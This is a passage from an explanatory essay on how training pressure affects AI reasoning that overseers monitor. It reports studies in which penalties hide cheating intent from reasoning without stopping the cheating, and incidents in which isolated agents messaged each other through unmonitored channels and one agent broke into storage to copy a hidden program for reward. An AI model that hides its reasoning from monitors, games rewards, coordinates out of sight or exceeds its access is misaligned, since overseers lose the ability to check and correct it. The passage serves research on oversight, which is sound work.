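An assistant's written reasoning also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and overseers read it for signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalizing these signs can remove the intent from the reasoning without stopping the cheating. Drori and colleagues reported the same year that penalizing only the output can have a similar effect on the reasoning.

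Shared credit helps explain the second result. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant cheats in every attempt and states its plan in half of them. A check on the output catches 30% of the cheats without a stated plan and 60% of those with one, because the output tends to repeat a stated plan. Each undetected cheat earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.4 with a stated plan and 0.7 without one. The average push against stating the plan is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 per attempt, even though nobody scores the reasoning. The cheating doesn't become less likely, because every attempt includes it.

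A trainer could apply the penalty only to the output's tokens and train the reasoning on the task reward alone. The penalty would then not act on the reasoning directly, but it might still affect it indirectly, because the same weights produce both kinds of text.

OpenAI tries to avoid grading models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during training. Its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that models graded this way may learn to write misleading reasoning. Despite this policy, some graders had access to the reasoning while recent OpenAI models were in training, as Redwood Research explained in its review of the post. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Hiding the reasoning from graders prevents direct pressure on it, but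 penalties on the output can still affect it.

Overseers also depend on models reasoning in text. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to do less of its reasoning visibly. If so, overseers have less to check, whether or not training pressure caused the change.

### Messages between isolated agents

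Agents can also coordinate out of sight without a code, by using an unmonitored channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training.

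In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the unauthorized communication began because agents generalized from training in which they were allowed to work together. It often started when one agent left a note for its own use and others found it. The communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes an agent that broke into the place where a hidden program was stored, copied the program and earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

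This links some of the cheating to outcome reward, but it doesn't show that the communication came from a particular way of assigning credit. OpenAI's post does not explain how training divided rewards among agents, and the rise during training could also have happened because the agents got better at finding and using a shared channel.

Whether agents benefit from sharing answers would depend heavily on how rewards are divided. Suppose two of eight attempts at the same task succeed under GRPO. If one successful agent shares its answer and the other six attempts then succeed, that agent's advantage falls from +1.73 to zero, so it gains nothing by sharing. A joint reward for the number of successes would instead credit it for those six successes. Individual rewards could therefore teach agents to read one another's messages, but would not directly explain why agents help others competing with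 them for credit.
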